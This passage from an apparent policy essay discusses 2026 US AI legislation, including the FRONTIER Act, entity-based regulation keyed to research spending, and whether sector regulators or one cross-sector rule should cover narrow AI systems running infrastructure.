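The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help to build other models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. As the roundup describes them, the changes would not extend the bill to narrow systems.

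*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the Senate had its own proposals but no schedule for voting on them. Semafor described a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that was still secret. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. A law based on those hazards could cover biological design tools of any size, but lawmakers could just as easily limit it to frontier models.

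Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, by 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says President Trump has objected angrily to anything that might hinder the industry. To override a veto, Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are opportunities for bipartisan laws, but that their scope and timing are uncertain.

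### Regulating the company

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework both consider spending, but they start with a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes starting with the company. Its sample wording would apply the law to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so duties can begin before a company trains any model.

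A law that covers the company can address several dangers that a trigger based on individual models misses, because a regulator can examine how the company uses all its models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. A company might also run dozens of such models together. Or it might own one model that is skilled at acting autonomously but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has the knowledge. Neither might seem alarming when tested separately, but the two could be dangerous together.

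Some risks arise within the company developing a model rather than in the model itself. A spy could steal the design of a training method, or an employee could sabotage the system that monitors for accidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with drugmakers, whose actions seldom make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

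They also point out that if duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A trigger based on the previous year's research spending avoids this problem, because cancelling a test doesn't change what the company has already spent.

A spending threshold also has problems. A company that copies others' methods may build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion, and once a developer publishes a model, a rule about the developer doesn't cover everyone who downloads it. Spending can also be hard to classify. Suppose a company spends $800 million on general-purpose models and $700 million on ranking advertisements. Under the sample wording, only the first sum would seem to count, so the company would have a reason to move shared chips and engineers into the advertising budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds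 for raising this kind of question, but a spending threshold raises it too. It may need fewer revisions, as they argue, because companies change more slowly than models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal deliberately excludes narrow systems. Its definition of research counts only work on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks," so a company could spend $5 billion on software that runs power grids without being covered. Removing that phrase would cover this company, but not a supplier with 40 employees whose cheap program dispatches half a region's electricity. Research spending measures the effort that goes into AI, and a system may need little effort to become important.

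### Sector regulators or one rule for everyone

If frontier laws leave out narrow systems, existing regulators could cover them field by field, or Congress could pass one impact-based rule for all fields. One argument for sector regulators is that they know their fields. An electricity regulator can state a threshold in megawatts and minutes, and a financial regulator can state one in the days a bank would need to change supplier. Both already have legal powers over the operators. The Securities and Exchange Commission quickly fixed its circuit breakers after the flash crash, which shows how useful such powers are. A new AI agency would have to learn each field and would often need the same records from the same companies as the existing regulators.

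The other main argument is about the burden of compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI, narrow or general, that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. They argue that an employer might have had to complete an assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Managers who feared the paperwork might have avoided AI or banned their staff from experimenting with it.

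The example shows the danger of a cross-sector rule with no threshold for importance, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that has one. If 100,000 firms each spent $20,000 on assessments, the total cost would be $2 billion. If the law covered only the 200 operators on whom a large part of some service depended, and each spent $500,000, the total would be $100 million.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, say that tying coverage to large research investments lets smaller innovators get on with their work. That is reasonable for frontier research, where small budgets usually mean weaker models, but not for infrastructure, where a 40-person software supplier may matter more than a retailer with 40,000 staff. Lawmakers could put the expensive duties, such as drills, on the utility that uses the software and require the supplier only to provide information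 and warn of changes.

The best argument for a cross-sector rule is that one AI supplier can serve several sectors. The same forecasting model might help to run 15 per cent each of a region's electricity, hospital beds and payments. If each regulator acts only at 20 per cent, none will act, yet one bad update could disrupt all three services at once, when hospitals would most need reliable power. Someone needs to see the three figures together. A cross-sector rule would also cover activities with no specialist regulator, such as a public agency's search for benefits fraud.

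These arguments support sharing information more than imposing identical duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that rules for frontier AI in the US and abroad repeatedly require developers to write safety frameworks, disclose them and assess their models' risks. A grid operator instead needs engineers who can take over by hand. Sector regulators could keep the detailed records, such as which power stations a program controls, and send a central office only the supplier, the model and the share of the service that relies on it. The central office's records would be less useful to an attacker than a full national inventory, though even a list of the most important suppliers would need protection.

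Neither House bill would create that office. The Kill Switch Act would have large AI companies send incident reports to Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department keep a register of frontier developers, but neither department would learn who supplied the dispatcher.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced might make some of this information harder to collect. It would let states regulate how people use AI, including through consumer and civil-rights law, but would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. The clause on incident reporting refers to safety incidents involving "an AI model", and the bill defines developers to include anyone who builds a model, even a small or specialized one. Read literally, the clause would let a state require reports from the utility that uses the dispatcher but not from the company that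 built it. A court might limit the clause to frontier AI, however, because its heading mentions only frontier AI.
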